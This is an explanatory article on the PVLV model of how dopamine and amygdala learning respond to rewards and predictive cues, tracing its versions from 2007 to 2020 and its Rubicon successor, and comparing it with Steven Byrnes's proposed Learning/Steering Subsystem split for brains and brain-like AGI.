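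If the two learning rates were swapped, the patch cells would remove the juice's burst before the amygdala had learned much, and the burst at the light would never grow beyond about 0.23. Mollick and colleagues accept that the patch cells must learn more slowly than the amygdala, and they predict that the burst at a cue will start to grow before the burst at the reward starts to shrink.

This is one of the model's riskier predictions, and the 2017 mouse experiment described earlier found the reverse order. If the burst at the reward disappears first, PVLV has little dopamine left to train the amygdala. A larger baseline in equation 1 would allow slow learning to continue, but it would also bring back the problem with the end of the juice. The published learning rule doesn't explain the mouse result, but the result doesn't refute the model outright, because other experiments have found orders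 that fit PVLV better.

### Evidence against a reward

Each learning site also has cells for the evidence against each US, which the example has left out so far. Mollick and colleagues treat this pairing of cells for and against each US as the model's second main principle, after the split between cue learning and US learning. The pairing lets the model record both that juice usually follows the light and that it sometimes does not, rather than combining the two facts into a single number.

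The student guide on pkg.go.dev demonstrates this with a cue that juice follows half the time. Early in training, the dopamine burst at this cue grows as fast as the burst at a cue that juice always follows. Pauses appear only later, because the network cannot detect an omission until it has learned to predict juice. Those pauses train the evidence-against cells, and the burst at the cue settles at about 0.5. Juice then causes a signal of about 0.5, and its omission causes one of about −0.5.

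Extinction uses the same cells. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, withholding juice drives the light's weight back to 0, leaving the animal in the same state as before training. But real animals often relearn an extinguished association faster than they first learned it. A single unexpected delivery of the US can bring the old response back without further pairing with the cue. The response also tends to return if the experimenter moves the animal to another place, which psychologists call renewal.

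In PVLV, each missing reward causes a pause, which strengthens connections to the evidence-against cells. These cells inhibit the evidence-for cells until the light no longer raises dopamine. The original connections from light to juice stay largely intact. They may weaken a little, since equation 2 lets a pause reduce the activity of a D1 cell, but inhibition causes most of the change. In the student guide's simulation, the evidence-for cells in the central amygdala still respond to the light after extinction, although the overall dopamine signal at the light has fallen below zero.

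Recordings give this arrangement solid support. In 2008, Herry and colleagues found cells in the basolateral amygdala that became more active over the course of extinction and were different from those that had become active during fear learning. Further evidence comes from conditioned inhibition, in which an animal learns that an extra cue means no reward. When Tobler, Dickinson and Schultz paired such a cue with a second reward cue that it had never accompanied, the animals' usual response to that reward cue disappeared. The inhibitory cue must therefore act on the expectation of reward in general, not only on the trained combination. PVLV reproduces the effect, but less completely, because some of its inhibitory learning goes to the original reward cue instead of the extra one.

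Herry and colleagues also found that extinction can persist when experimenters silence the basolateral amygdala with a drug, which fits PVLV less well. In the model, the central amygdala gets all its learned evidence against a reward from the basolateral amygdala, so silencing the basolateral amygdala should bring the old response back. Mollick and colleagues suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex stores part of the extinction memory and acts on the central amygdala through a direct pathway, which the model doesn't include.

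In PVLV, extinction in the amygdala depends on dopamine pauses, which depend on the patch cells and the habenula. This leads to the testable prediction that silencing the patch cells would impair extinction even in an animal with a healthy amygdala and prefrontal cortex.

### How closely the simulations match experiments

Mollick and colleagues compare the model's output with published recordings or behavioural results and point out that the shapes agree, but they report no numerical measure of fit. The simulation's time steps are also too coarse to show fast details, such as a burst that turns into a pause.

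*Coexisting bursts (1a).* In recordings that Ljungberg, Apicella and Schultz published in 1992, dopamine cells fired strongly after both the cue and the reward early in training, and mainly after the cue once training was complete. The model goes through the same stages, as expected, because its two separate systems almost inevitably produce both bursts for a while. The authors acknowledge that some TD models can produce them too, including models that average their estimates over neighbouring moments and models in which the animal has to infer a situation it cannot see. The match therefore shows that PVLV can reproduce this pattern, but it isn't evidence for PVLV over those models.

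*Longer delays (1d).* PVLV reproduces the burst that remains at the reward after a long wait when its timing signal is weakened by hand. Fiorillo, Newsome and Schultz's 2008 recordings also showed that the burst at the cue shrank only modestly as the wait grew. The model matches this because the cue stays on until the reward and the amygdala's input hardly weakens. The recordings came from two monkeys, and the published comparison uses the one more sensitive to delay.

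Mollick and colleagues use the same simulation to model a difference between rats. When a lever signals food, some rats, known as sign-trackers, approach the lever, while others, known as goal-trackers, go to where the food will appear. Flagel and colleagues reported in 2011 that sign-trackers had more dopamine at the cue and lost almost all of their dopamine response to the food, even with a wait of about eight seconds between the two. To imitate sign-trackers, Mollick and colleagues strengthen the timing signal and the cues' connections to the matrix cells.

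The simulation has two adjustable settings and only two differences to explain, so a match is easy to get. The result also fits poorly with the claim that the PV system is critical for goal-tracking, because the simulation gives goal-trackers the weaker PV learning. One possible answer is that the dopamine burst at the food never goes away, so it keeps training the rat to visit the food cup. Goal-tracking would then be a consequence of weak PV learning, which is a different claim.

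*Relearning after extinction (2a).* The model relearns an extinguished association faster than it first learned it, and extinction takes slightly longer than the original learning, as it usually does in animals. Relearning is fast mainly because the modellers set connections to the evidence-against cells to weaken quickly when reward returns. Mutual inhibition between the two sets of cells then speeds up the switch. The comparison with animals is indirect, because the experiment counted rats' visits to a food dispenser while the simulation shows dopamine. Relearning can be slower than first learning if extinction has gone on long enough, but the modellers do not report testing that case.

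*Renewal (2b).* A code such as ABA gives the settings used for training, extinction and testing, in that order. Corcoran and colleagues found in 2005 that an extinguished response stayed low when animals were tested where extinction had taken place (ABB), and returned when they were tested anywhere else, whether or not they had been trained there (ABA, AAB and ABC). PVLV gives the same pattern.

The wiring makes this result almost inevitable. Each of the 36 context units stands for one cue in one of three settings, and these units connect only to the evidence-against cells. Moving to a new setting switches off the units that carried the extinction learning and switches on others that have learned nothing, so nothing opposes the original association. Real renewal is often graded, with AAB the weakest form. Mollick and colleagues would explain the gradation with slow-learning connections from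 the hippocampus that the model leaves out. The simulation shows that connecting context to only the evidence-against cells is enough to cause renewal. It is less clear that the brain is wired this way, because Herry and colleagues also found that the hippocampus connects to the evidence-for cells, and hippocampal lesions have abolished renewal in some experiments and spared it in others.

*Partial blocking (3a).* Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz reported in 2001 that most dopamine cells did not respond to a blocked cue, such as a sound added to a light that already predicts juice, but a minority did. The model also gives a small burst to the blocked cue. This is perhaps the most interesting match, because the simplest prediction-error account would give no burst.

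However, the problem with equation 1 also affects this explanation. Mollick and colleagues say that the juice still adds some activity in the amygdala after it stops causing a dopamine burst, and that this activity drives learning about the sound. With δ at 0 and a baseline near 0, the model should learn almost nothing about the sound. A larger baseline would help learning when the juice arrives but harm it at least as much when the juice ends. A faint leftover burst, repeated over many trials, would be enough for the model to learn about the sound, but the paper does not say that this happens. Finding out would require running the code with the baseline at zero.

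The simulations cover twelve sets of findings with one architecture, and they are more persuasive together than individually. The authors' impression is that few major features of the model remain free to vary. That may be true of the wiring, but learning rates, gains and the strength of the timing signal can still vary, and several of the matches to the findings depend on them.

### A fixed list of rewards and punishments

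All this learning forms associations with a list of eight USs that the modellers wrote. Training can change which cues predict juice, and the predictions of when juice will arrive and where it won't, but it cannot create a ninth US, turn a food cell into a shock cell, or reclassify a reward as a punishment. In the software port by O'Reilly and colleagues, two short tables in the code list the eight names.

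This leaves room for a lot of learned value. A coin could become attractive by predicting food, and it could come to cause a dopamine burst as large as the one food first caused, but only by activating the food cells. If warmth mattered to the animal but had no channel of its own, the network could not learn its value, however often warmth followed the light. The modellers would have to assign warmth to one of the units marked "other" or build a new channel, with its own cells in the amygdala and ventral striatum. Mollick and colleagues say that adding channels is easy, but the network cannot add them by learning.

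The learned parts also receive no information about the animal's current needs, such as hunger or thirst. If the monkey drinks its fill of juice, the juice becomes worth less to it, but the light will still cause its old burst the next time it comes on. The burst will shrink only after further trials with the less valuable juice.

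## How the division changed from the 2007 model to the current software

Every version of PVLV has one system that predicts rewards and a separate one that learns what cues are worth. In the 2007, 2010 and 2014 versions, a cue could gain value only from a primary reward such as juice. In the 2020 version, a cue could also gain value from another cue that the animal had already learned to value.

### The 2007 rule

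The 2007 model is much smaller than the 2020 one. It has no habenula and no basolateral amygdala, and it treats reward as a single number. The PV system compares two quantities. PVₑ is the value of the reward arriving now, which the experimenter sets and O'Reilly and colleagues match to the lateral hypothalamus. PVᵢ is the reward that the ventral striatum expects now. The difference between them trains the expectation:

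δ_PV = PVₑ − PVᵢ

Δw = ε δ_PV x

As before, x is the activity of an input, w is the strength of its connection and ε is the learning rate. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, applied at every moment.

The LV system, which the 2007 paper places in the central amygdala, has nearly the same rule but is usually switched off:

Δw = ε (PVₑ − LVₑ) x, if a primary reward is present or expected

Δw = 0, otherwise

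LVₑ is the value that the amygdala gives to the current cues. A reward counts as present or expected when PVₑ or PVᵢ passes a threshold. A second quantity, LVᵢ, follows the same rule with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.05, so it serves as a slow record of what the cue used to be worth. The cue's contribution to dopamine is

δ_LV = LVₑ − LVᵢ

This difference is negative if a cue's value has recently fallen. The basic version of the model uses δ_PV as the dopamine signal when a reward is present or expected, and δ_LV otherwise.

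Switching the LV rule off protects what the amygdala has learned. When the light comes on, no juice is present, so PVₑ is 0. If the rule ran at that moment, it would pull the light's value towards 0 on every trial.

The design also prevents the runaway loop described earlier. Suppose each burst at the light raised the light's own value by a tenth. A light with a value of 0.5 would pass 1 after eight presentations, even if juice never came again. Missing juice would cause pauses at first, but these would fade as the ventral striatum unlearned its prediction of juice, while the light's value kept rising. The animal could never unlearn the association. It also could not distinguish a light that juice always follows from one that juice follows half the time, because both values would climb to the maximum. O'Reilly and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier model by Brown, Bullock and Grossberg,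 in which the burst at a cue trains the pathway that produced it. In the 2007 model, dopamine does not appear in the LV rule, and the amygdala learns directly from the reward.

### Benefits and costs of learning only from rewards

Because the LV system learns when the reward arrives, it does not need a reliable sequence of events between cue and reward. O'Reilly and colleagues tested this by placing a random number of irrelevant stimuli, up to 12, between cue and reward, and giving the reward on as few as one trial in ten. PVLV still produced a burst at the cue under the hardest conditions, while a simple TD learner failed as rewards became rarer and delays longer. The comparison favours PVLV somewhat, since the cue stayed on throughout the delay and the TD learner had no eligibility trace, a fading record of recent inputs that helps TD bridge gaps. O'Reilly and colleagues say that some version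 of TD could probably handle the task.

The threshold may also have helped PVLV in this test while making it less accurate. The model codes no reward as 0.5 and a full reward as 1, and by default an expectation has to exceed 0.8 to switch LV learning on. If juice follows a light half the time, the expectation settles near 0.75. Taken at face value, these settings mean that the LV system learns only on rewarded trials, so it should come to value the light as if juice always followed. The light would then reliably trigger a dopamine burst, but in recordings the size of the burst at a cue varies with the average reward.

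Extinction also depends on the threshold. Once the juice stops, the LV system can unlearn the light's value only while the PV system's expectation of juice stays above the threshold. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore had to make the excitatory LV connections learn slightly faster than the PV connections. Otherwise the expectation would fall below the threshold before the LV system finished unlearning, and the light would keep some of its old value.

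### Second-order conditioning without learned value

Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts juice, and the experimenter then plays a tone before the light without giving any juice. The animal often begins to respond to the tone as well, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. A TD learner produces this automatically, because the prediction error at the light raises the value of whatever came before it.

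The 2007 LV system cannot learn about the tone, since the tone never occurs together with a primary reward. But the dopamine burst at the light still reaches the rest of the brain, where it can strengthen a link between the tone and the animal's response, such as salivating, or a link in the cortex between the tone and the light. O'Reilly and colleagues simulated the cortical link. After training, the tone reactivated the cortical pattern for the light, which caused a dopamine burst through the light's existing connections.

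They chose this version because the model had no good way to represent responses, although they thought the first possibility was more important in animals. Rizley and Rescorla showed in 1972 that extinguishing the response to the light usually leaves the response to the tone intact. If the tone worked only by calling up the light, it should have lost its effect too. The 2007 model therefore makes the unusual prediction that after the response to the light has been extinguished, the animal should still respond to the tone, but the tone should no longer cause a dopamine burst.

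The best evidence for keeping second-order conditioning out of the LV system came from a 1996 study of rats by Hatfield and colleagues. Damage to the basolateral amygdala impaired second-order conditioning, but damage to the central amygdala, where the model places LV, did not.

O'Reilly and colleagues also pointed out that third-order conditioning seems to be weak or absent. They found no published demonstration of it and argued that this should worry supporters of TD, which treats every link in a chain alike. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a system that passes value from cue to cue can also make third-order conditioning hard to detect. The light loses value each time it appears without juice, which limits how much value the tone can gain. If the light starts at 1 and loses a tenth of its value per trial, while the tone closes a fifth of the gap between its own value and the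 light's, the tone peaks at about 0.54 after six trials. A third cue trained the same way on the tone would peak at about 0.29, and a fourth at about 0.16.

### 2010: a biological reason for the restriction

The 2007 restriction solved a computational problem, but it left open how a brain would enforce it. Dopamine fibres reach the amygdala in large numbers, and a dopamine burst at a light is chemically the same as one at juice. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2010), in *Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning*, considered three reasons why only the second might train the central amygdala:

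- The burst at the light may arrive too soon after the light. If a connection has to be active for some minimum time, perhaps 200 milliseconds, before dopamine can change it, only the later burst at the juice will work.
- Inhibitory cells in the lateral part of the central amygdala may block learning at the wrong moments.
- Dopamine may not train these cells at all, and the juice signal from the hypothalamus may do so by itself.

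They preferred the first explanation, which Tan and Bullock had already proposed for the striatum. The third was closest to the code, but it fitted poorly with the dense dopamine supply to the amygdala and with the finding that most dopamine cells do not come to respond to a blocked cue. The 2010 model still kept the old restriction, so its code no longer matched their preferred account of the brain. They proposed testing whether dopamine matters in the central amygdala by injecting drugs that block it there. If it does matter, the drugs should stop a cue from coming to trigger a dopamine burst.

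The review also argued that the dopamine burst at a learned cue can train an action, even though it cannot train another cue's value. Pigeons that see a light paired with food begin to peck the light, even though pecking has no effect on the food. In experiments that Tomie published in 1981, pigeons first saw a green light paired with food, and then the same light with a white line across it. Blocking should have prevented them from learning about the line, yet they pecked at the line alone at high rates from the first test trials in all four versions of the experiment. Hazy and colleagues explain that the green light still caused a dopamine burst, timed to strengthen pecking at the line. Damage to the central amygdala impairs animals' ability to learn such responses but not to perform them once learned, which supports this account.

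Hazy and colleagues made three further changes to the division:

- They assigned the pauses at missing rewards to the lateral habenula, which the 2020 model later represented explicitly.
- They moved the step that keeps bursts brief out of the LV system. In 2007, connections from a cue weakened temporarily with use. In 2010, the amygdala stayed active for as long as the cue did, as it does in recordings, and a later stage calculated the change in its activity.
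- They added a novelty value to the dopamine signal, which starts at 1 for a new stimulus and shrinks each time the stimulus appears. A new light could now cause a burst before the animal had learned anything about it. This burst encourages the larger model to hold the light in working memory, but it does not train the light's learned value.

They also regard the strength of the connections onto dopamine cells as relatively fixed, but say it could be "either hardwired during ontogeny, acquired during early development, or some combination thereof". They therefore allow that a connection that is fixed in the model may be learned early in the animal's life.

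### 2014: learned value as the chance of reaching a goal

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) applies the model to foraging instead of experiments in a laboratory cage. A simulated rat looks for water, meat, sugar and vegetables in a maze with four arms, each marked by a coloured landmark. On each run, the program makes the rat short of two things, such as water and vitamins. These needs help it select a goal, which then affects its dopamine. The 2007 and 2020 models don't include this influence of bodily needs.

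In this version, LV_g estimates the probability that the rat will reach goal g soon. The authors add that the number need not be a true probability, as long as it rises when the goal gets closer. The dopamine signal from learned value is

δ_LV = Σ g(t) [LV_g(t) − LV_g(t−1)]

where g(t) is how strongly the rat is pursuing that goal, and the sum runs over all its goals. If a thirsty rat's estimate for water goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9 as it nears the blue landmark, and g is 1, it gets signals of 0.3 and 0.4 along the way. If it turns back and the estimate drops to 0.5, the signal is −0.4. For a rat that is not pursuing water, g is 0 and the same walk produces no signal. Dopamine therefore rewards progress and can train the movements that brought the rat closer.

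The rat learns the value of what it sees only at the water. A few steps away, the landmark looks similar to how it looks at the water, so the amygdala still responds, but less strongly. As the rat gets closer, its view becomes more like the view at the water, so the estimate rises without learned value having to spread backwards from each view to the one before it.

The learning rule is

Δw = g ε δ_PV (PV_g − LV_g) x, only if PV_g > 0

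This restriction is even tighter than the 2007 one, because the reward must be present, not merely expected. O'Reilly and colleagues explain that primary rewards must keep confirming learned value, so that it "cannot take on a life of its own".

The rule now includes dopamine, but only the part caused by the primary reward. A negative dopamine signal was meant to weaken a cue when an expected reward stops coming, but the printed equation does not do this. If no reward arrives, PV_g is 0 and the rule is switched off. If the rat expects a reward of 1 and gets 0.5, and LV_g is also 1, both δ_PV and the difference in brackets are −0.5. Their product is positive, so the disappointing reward strengthens the cue. The 2020 rule avoids this problem by using the absolute value of the dopamine signal.

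### 2020: a minimum gap replaces the restriction

In 2020, Mollick and colleagues built the timing explanation into the model by requiring a gap of at least 50 to 100 milliseconds between cue and US. This gap stops a dopamine burst triggered by the light from strengthening the light's own learned association, so they no longer had to exclude cue-driven dopamine from the amygdala's learning.

Suppose a tone comes on one step before a trained light, and no juice follows:

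1. When the tone comes on, the food cells in the amygdala hardly respond.
2. When the light comes on, its trained connections activate the food cells, and the dopamine cells burst.
3. The tone was on one step earlier and the food cells have just become more active, so the tone's connections to those cells strengthen.

The rule does not depend on whether juice caused the burst. Mollick and colleagues say that the change lets the model support second-order conditioning in the basolateral amygdala, which Hatfield and colleagues had found necessary for it. The 2007 model had assigned this learning to the cortex and perhaps the basolateral amygdala, which by 2020 was part of the LV system.

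| Version | What trains a cue's value | What prevents the runaway loop | Can one cue give value to another within the LV system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The primary reward | Learning only when a reward is present or expected | No |
| 2010 | The primary reward | The same rule in the code, with timing as the proposed biological reason | No |
| 2014 | The primary reward and the dopamine it causes | Learning only when a reward is present | No |
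| 2020 | A change in amygdala activity, scaled by dopamine from any source | A minimum gap between the cue and the event that trains it | Yes |

The new safeguard works only if the burst returns to the amygdala before the minimum gap passes. Hazy and colleagues stated this condition in 2010, when they put the gap at 200 milliseconds or more. A gap of 50 milliseconds leaves much less time for a signal to travel from the amygdala to the dopamine cells and back. If the trip takes longer, the light will already have been on long enough for its own burst to strengthen it. The simulation cannot test whether the burst returns in time, because the light and its burst fall within the same 100-millisecond step. Mollick and colleagues plan a continuous-time version, which would have to deal with this problem.

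The 2020 model also no longer requires a primary reward each time the animal learns. A tone can acquire value even if the animal has never received a reward after hearing it. This is often useful, since an animal that had to find food after every new cue would learn slowly. It also lets errors spread. If the light no longer predicts juice but the animal has not yet learned this, the tone will acquire some of the light's outdated value.

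Primary rewards still limit this learning. The missing juice also trains the cells that hold evidence against juice, so the same procedure can teach the animal both that the tone leads to a valuable light and that juice will not come, which is conditioned inhibition. Mollick and colleagues say the model can account for both lessons because it has opposing sets of cells. But the model now corrects the first lesson after it is learned, whereas the 2007 rule prevented it from being learned. Byrnes's proposal also relies on correction, through an override rule that lets innate circuits replace a learned estimate.

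### Axon and Rubicon

O'Reilly's group later moved this work to Axon, a simulator in which simulated neurons send individual spikes. In Axon, PVLV's goal-driven successor is called Rubicon, after the river that Caesar crossed, because the model distinguishes choosing a goal from being committed to one.

The software's documentation describes Rubicon as a mixture of trained layers and hand-written equations. Layers representing the amygdala and the ventral striatum learn, much as they do in PVLV. The equations compute the bodily drives, the activity of the lateral habenula and the dopamine signal, taking some of their inputs from the trained layers. Each drive drifts towards a baseline and falls when the animal consumes the matching US. The drive also scales the value of that US, so water is worth less after a long drink.

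Rubicon calculates from the state of the simulated body what the experimenter sets by hand in the 2020 model. This brings Rubicon closer to the job that Byrnes gives the hypothalamus, but the calculation is still fixed. Experience can change which cues make the simulated animal expect water, but the programmers decide that thirst exists, how quickly it returns and how much a drink reduces it.

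## The proposal to split brains and brain-like AGI into a Learning and a Steering Subsystem

Steven Byrnes thinks evolution divided the whole brain into innate needs and learned ways of meeting them, much as Rubicon's programmers divided their model. He thinks programmers will do the same if they build a brain-like AGI. He argues this in two posts, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* and *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, which he last revised in January 2026.

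Human and squirrel cortices run roughly similar learning algorithms, but each animal's cortex learns to do things that help that animal. Byrnes explains the difference mainly by what trains each cortex. For example, the human brainstem might reward the cortex for gaining social status, while the squirrel brainstem might reward it for burying nuts in autumn. Similarly, the same machine learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on its reward and data.

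### What counts as learning from scratch

A part of the brain learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A blank flash drive and a neural network with random starting weights both fit this definition. The hippocampus is the easiest biological example, because it stores memories of events and can't help the animal until it has stored some.

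The definition allows a lot of innate structure. The genome can specify the learning rule, how a region turns what it has learned into outputs, the large-scale wiring between regions and how fast each region learns. Byrnes would still apply the term to a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places. PVLV's D1 and D2 labels, its learning rates and the gates from the amygdala to the ventral striatum are innate structure of this kind if the genome specifies them. They govern how cells learn but contain no information about which light predicts juice.

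Learning from scratch is also narrower than plasticity, which covers any lasting change in neurons or their connections. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus stores something like a running count of fights won, and makes the mouse more aggressive as the count rises. The superior colliculus keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and corrects them if the animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this alignment might take as few as eight adjustable numbers. Making such circuits bigger would not obviously make them better, whereas systems that learn from scratch usually improve with size.

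Byrnes accepts that there could be a grey area between the two, but he says that every example he has seen falls clearly on one side. This makes his division harder to refute than it first appears, because someone who finds learning in the brainstem also has to show that it involves many adjustable parameters.

### Which areas belong to which subsystem

Byrnes puts three large structures in the Learning Subsystem:

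- the whole cortex, defined broadly enough to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala
- the extended striatum, which includes the caudate, putamen, nucleus accumbens, lateral septum and another part of the amygdala
- the cerebellum, at the back of the brain

The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, but also includes the habenula, the pineal gland and parts of the pallidum. Byrnes no longer counts the thalamus as learning from scratch, because it does more than take part in the cortex's learning.

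Some of his evidence comes from newborns. Morton and Johnson concluded in 1991 that structures below the cortex mainly control what newborns perceive and do. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. Such evidence is hard to interpret, as Byrnes says, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and learning can begin in the womb.

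His next argument is that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, even though different areas handle vision, language and planning. If all areas run roughly the same algorithm, the differences between them must come largely from what each one receives and learns. Another argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, can hardly specify every connection. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a comparable structure. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the mixed signals can use them only by learning what they mean.

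Byrnes gets most of his confidence from years of trying to explain facts about the brain and behaviour on the assumption that these areas learn from scratch. He keeps finding explanations that satisfy him. This is a reason for him to continue, but it is weaker evidence for anyone else, since he both produces the explanations and judges them.

The arguments are also weakest for the amygdala and the ventral striatum, where PVLV's learning takes place. The evidence from newborns, uniformity and granule cells mostly concerns the cortex and cerebellum. Byrnes, who says he seems to be the first person to write the phrase "striatal uniformity", bases the idea on the striatum's development from a single embryonic structure and on one type of neuron that seems to occur throughout it.

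O'Reilly seems to agree with Byrnes that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes reports that O'Reilly endorsed this view in an interview, also citing Morton and Johnson.

A commenter on the post raised the most detailed objection. Cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals that have never seen because experimenters kept their eyelids closed. The cortex also contains orderly maps of the senses, which are similar across species that diverged as much as 64 million years ago. The commenter argued that edges have existed for as long as eyes have, so we should expect evolution to have given the cortex some structure before learning begins.

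Byrnes allows for learning before the eyes open. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the developing retina, and the cortex could learn from them as if they were images. This reply preserves the hypothesis but weakens it, because if the waves produce edge-detecting cells in the same places in every animal, the genome has in effect specified the outcome, even though the cells develop through learning.

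### Why each subsystem needs its own senses

A dark shape growing larger in the upper part of a mouse's view is often an approaching bird. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and connects directly to another circuit that makes the animal run. A mouse that had to learn this response by trial and error might be killed before it learned to run.

Byrnes argues that evolution could not have used the visual cortex as the detector. Some cells there may come to respond to expanding dark shapes, but which ones do depends on how learning goes in each mouse. The genome is the same whatever the mouse later sees, so it cannot direct a connection to the right cells. The detector has to be in a structure where the genome can specify what particular cells respond to, which for vision is the superior colliculus.

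Byrnes finds the same doubling in other senses. Taste signals go to the gustatory cortex and also to a nucleus in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Smells reach the cortex and amygdala, and seem to reach the Steering Subsystem through a separate, little-known pathway. Byrnes considers this duplication good design and would copy it in an AGI, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden has cited it as an example of clumsy evolutionary design. In his view, one set of inputs can trigger innate reactions from birth, while the other can be used to learn patterns too specific for evolution to have built in, such as the smell of one particular tree.

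The argument is strongest for concepts that vary from one life to another, such as soy sauce or debt, because no genome could specify a connection to the cells that represent them. The argument is weaker for simple visual features, because the maps in the visual cortex are fairly predictable. Cells for the upper part of the view lie in roughly the same place in every mouse, so the genome could in principle direct a connection there. But that connection would also carry signals about everything else in that part of the view, so the mouse would still need something more selective to detect birds.

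Programmers of a brain-like AGI would face the same problem. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the preprint version of the series, describes a "reward function slot" in the source code where they can put whatever they want. But a reward function written before training cannot refer to the system's concept of curing Alzheimer's disease, because the system does not have one yet. Unlike evolution, programmers could look for the concept in the trained system. Byrnes supports such work but doubts that it will be enough, because the system would contain millions of learned items and would keep changing them as it ran.

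### How thought assessors connect concepts to innate reactions

Innate reactions clearly do respond to learned concepts. People salivate at the thought of lunch and feel their hearts race before a painful medical procedure. Byrnes explains this with thought assessors, learned evaluators that he places mostly in the extended striatum. There may be hundreds of them, each trained to predict a different signal in the Steering Subsystem. They work as follows:

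1. The cortex produces a thought, such as the plan of going upstairs to fetch a sweater.
2. Each assessor receives signals from the cells that are active in the thought and turns them into a single number. One number might predict eating, another the release of a stress hormone, and another how good the thought is overall, which Byrnes calls its valence.
3. The numbers go to the Steering Subsystem, which also has its own information about pain, hunger, taste and so on.
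4. For each number, innate circuits either accept the prediction or override it with a value of their own.
5. The resulting value takes effect. The body releases the hormone, for example, or the cortex keeps the thought or drops it.
6. The same value also returns to the assessor as the answer it should have given a fraction of a second earlier, and the assessor's connections change accordingly.

While the person climbs the stairs, the brainstem receives no evidence about the sweater, so it uses the positive prediction and the person keeps going. Once the sweater is on, the brainstem receives signals about warmth and touch and overrides the prediction with a value based on them. If the sweater is unpleasantly itchy, this value is lower than the prediction, and the thought of fetching that sweater becomes less attractive.

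The genome only has to specify where each assessor's output goes and which signal trains it. The assessor then learns to use whatever activity in the cortex helps to predict that signal, so the genome doesn't have to specify which cells represent sweaters.

Byrnes describes the learning rule in words and diagrams, but a simple equation captures it. Let p be the assessor's prediction, R the value that innate circuits supply in an override, and s the value that takes effect:

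s(t) = p(t), if the Steering Subsystem accepts the prediction

s(t) = R(t), if it overrides the prediction

The assessor's connections then change by

Δw = ε [s(t) − p(t−τ)] x(t−τ)

where x is the activity of an input and τ is a short delay, perhaps 0.3 seconds. In an override, the assessor learns to predict R slightly in advance. If the Steering Subsystem accepts the prediction and nothing else changes, p(t) equals p(t−τ), the error is 0 and the assessor learns nothing. If it accepts the prediction while the situation changes, the new prediction becomes the target for the old one. This last case is TD learning without a reward or a discount.

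TD learning can be slow because value moves back only one short step at a time. A month contains nearly nine million steps of 0.3 seconds, yet people can plan a holiday a month ahead without millions of past holidays to learn from. Byrnes's explanation is that the thought stays active throughout the delay. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so a single lunch can be enough to connect the idea with eating. The 2007 version of PVLV had a similar advantage, because its cue stayed on until the reward came.

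The rule implies that a false prediction can sustain itself. Byrnes illustrates this with a story that the therapist David Burns tells about his fear of heights. A drama teacher had Burns stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly disappeared and did not return. According to Byrnes, the assessors kept predicting danger and the brainstem kept accepting the prediction, until an innate circuit overrode the fear because nothing was happening, and that override retrained the assessors. The sudden change fits this account better than a gradual one would, but the evidence is one man's memory of an event at school.

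Much of the account depends on the innate rules for when to override, but Byrnes gives only examples. For digestive enzymes, he suggests that the brainstem overrides the prediction if the animal is eating without enough enzymes, or if it has been producing them for a long time and no food has come. Every assessor would need such rules. Byrnes says he has only worked through the circuit in his head, not simulated it. He also says that real circuits probably take a weighted average of the prediction and their own estimate instead of switching between them.

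### Comparison with PVLV's 2007 learning rule

The 2007 learned value (LV) rule of O'Reilly and colleagues also has two modes, since it is switched off unless a primary reward is present or expected. Both rules use innate value to correct the learned estimate, and they protect that estimate when there is nothing to correct it with.

| Situation | PVLV in 2007 | Byrnes's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A reward arrives | The estimate moves towards its value | The estimate moves towards the override |
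| Nothing changes, and no reward is due | Learning is switched off | Learning is on, but the error is 0 |
| A tone gives way to a valued light, with no reward | The tone gains nothing | The tone gains part of the light's value |
| An expected reward does not arrive | The estimate moves towards the value of no reward | The estimate falls if innate circuits override it or a later prediction is lower |

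The third row shows the most important difference. Suppose the light already predicts a value of 0.8, the learning rate is 0.5 and the tone's value starts at 0. After one pairing with the light, the tone's value is 0.4 under Byrnes's rule and 0 under the 2007 rule. The 2020 version of PVLV also lets value pass from one cue to another, so on this point it is closer to Byrnes's rule than to the earlier model.

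The two rules also differ in what detects a missing reward. PVLV relies on the learned expectation in the ventral striatum. In Byrnes's account, innate circuits decide whether to override an assessor, although they may use other assessors' predictions to do so. These circuits can therefore correct an assessor even if the animal has never learned when to expect the reward, but they may take much longer.

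Unlike textbook TD learning, neither rule adds up future rewards. Suppose a light stays on while two drops of juice arrive, each worth 1. A TD learner with no discounting values the light at 2, the sum of the rewards to come. Byrnes's assessor values it at 1 because it predicts only the next override. The 2007 LV system also values it at 1, because it learns the value of the reward present at each moment. Byrnes supports his choice by observing that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. He thinks the brain's rule is probably not exactly this one, but is much closer to it than to a sum.

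### Evidence from cell types

If the Steering Subsystem contains hundreds of separate innate circuits, it should need many cell types, while a general learning system could repeat a few types many times. Chen and Macosko (2026) argue in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the mouse brain follows this pattern.

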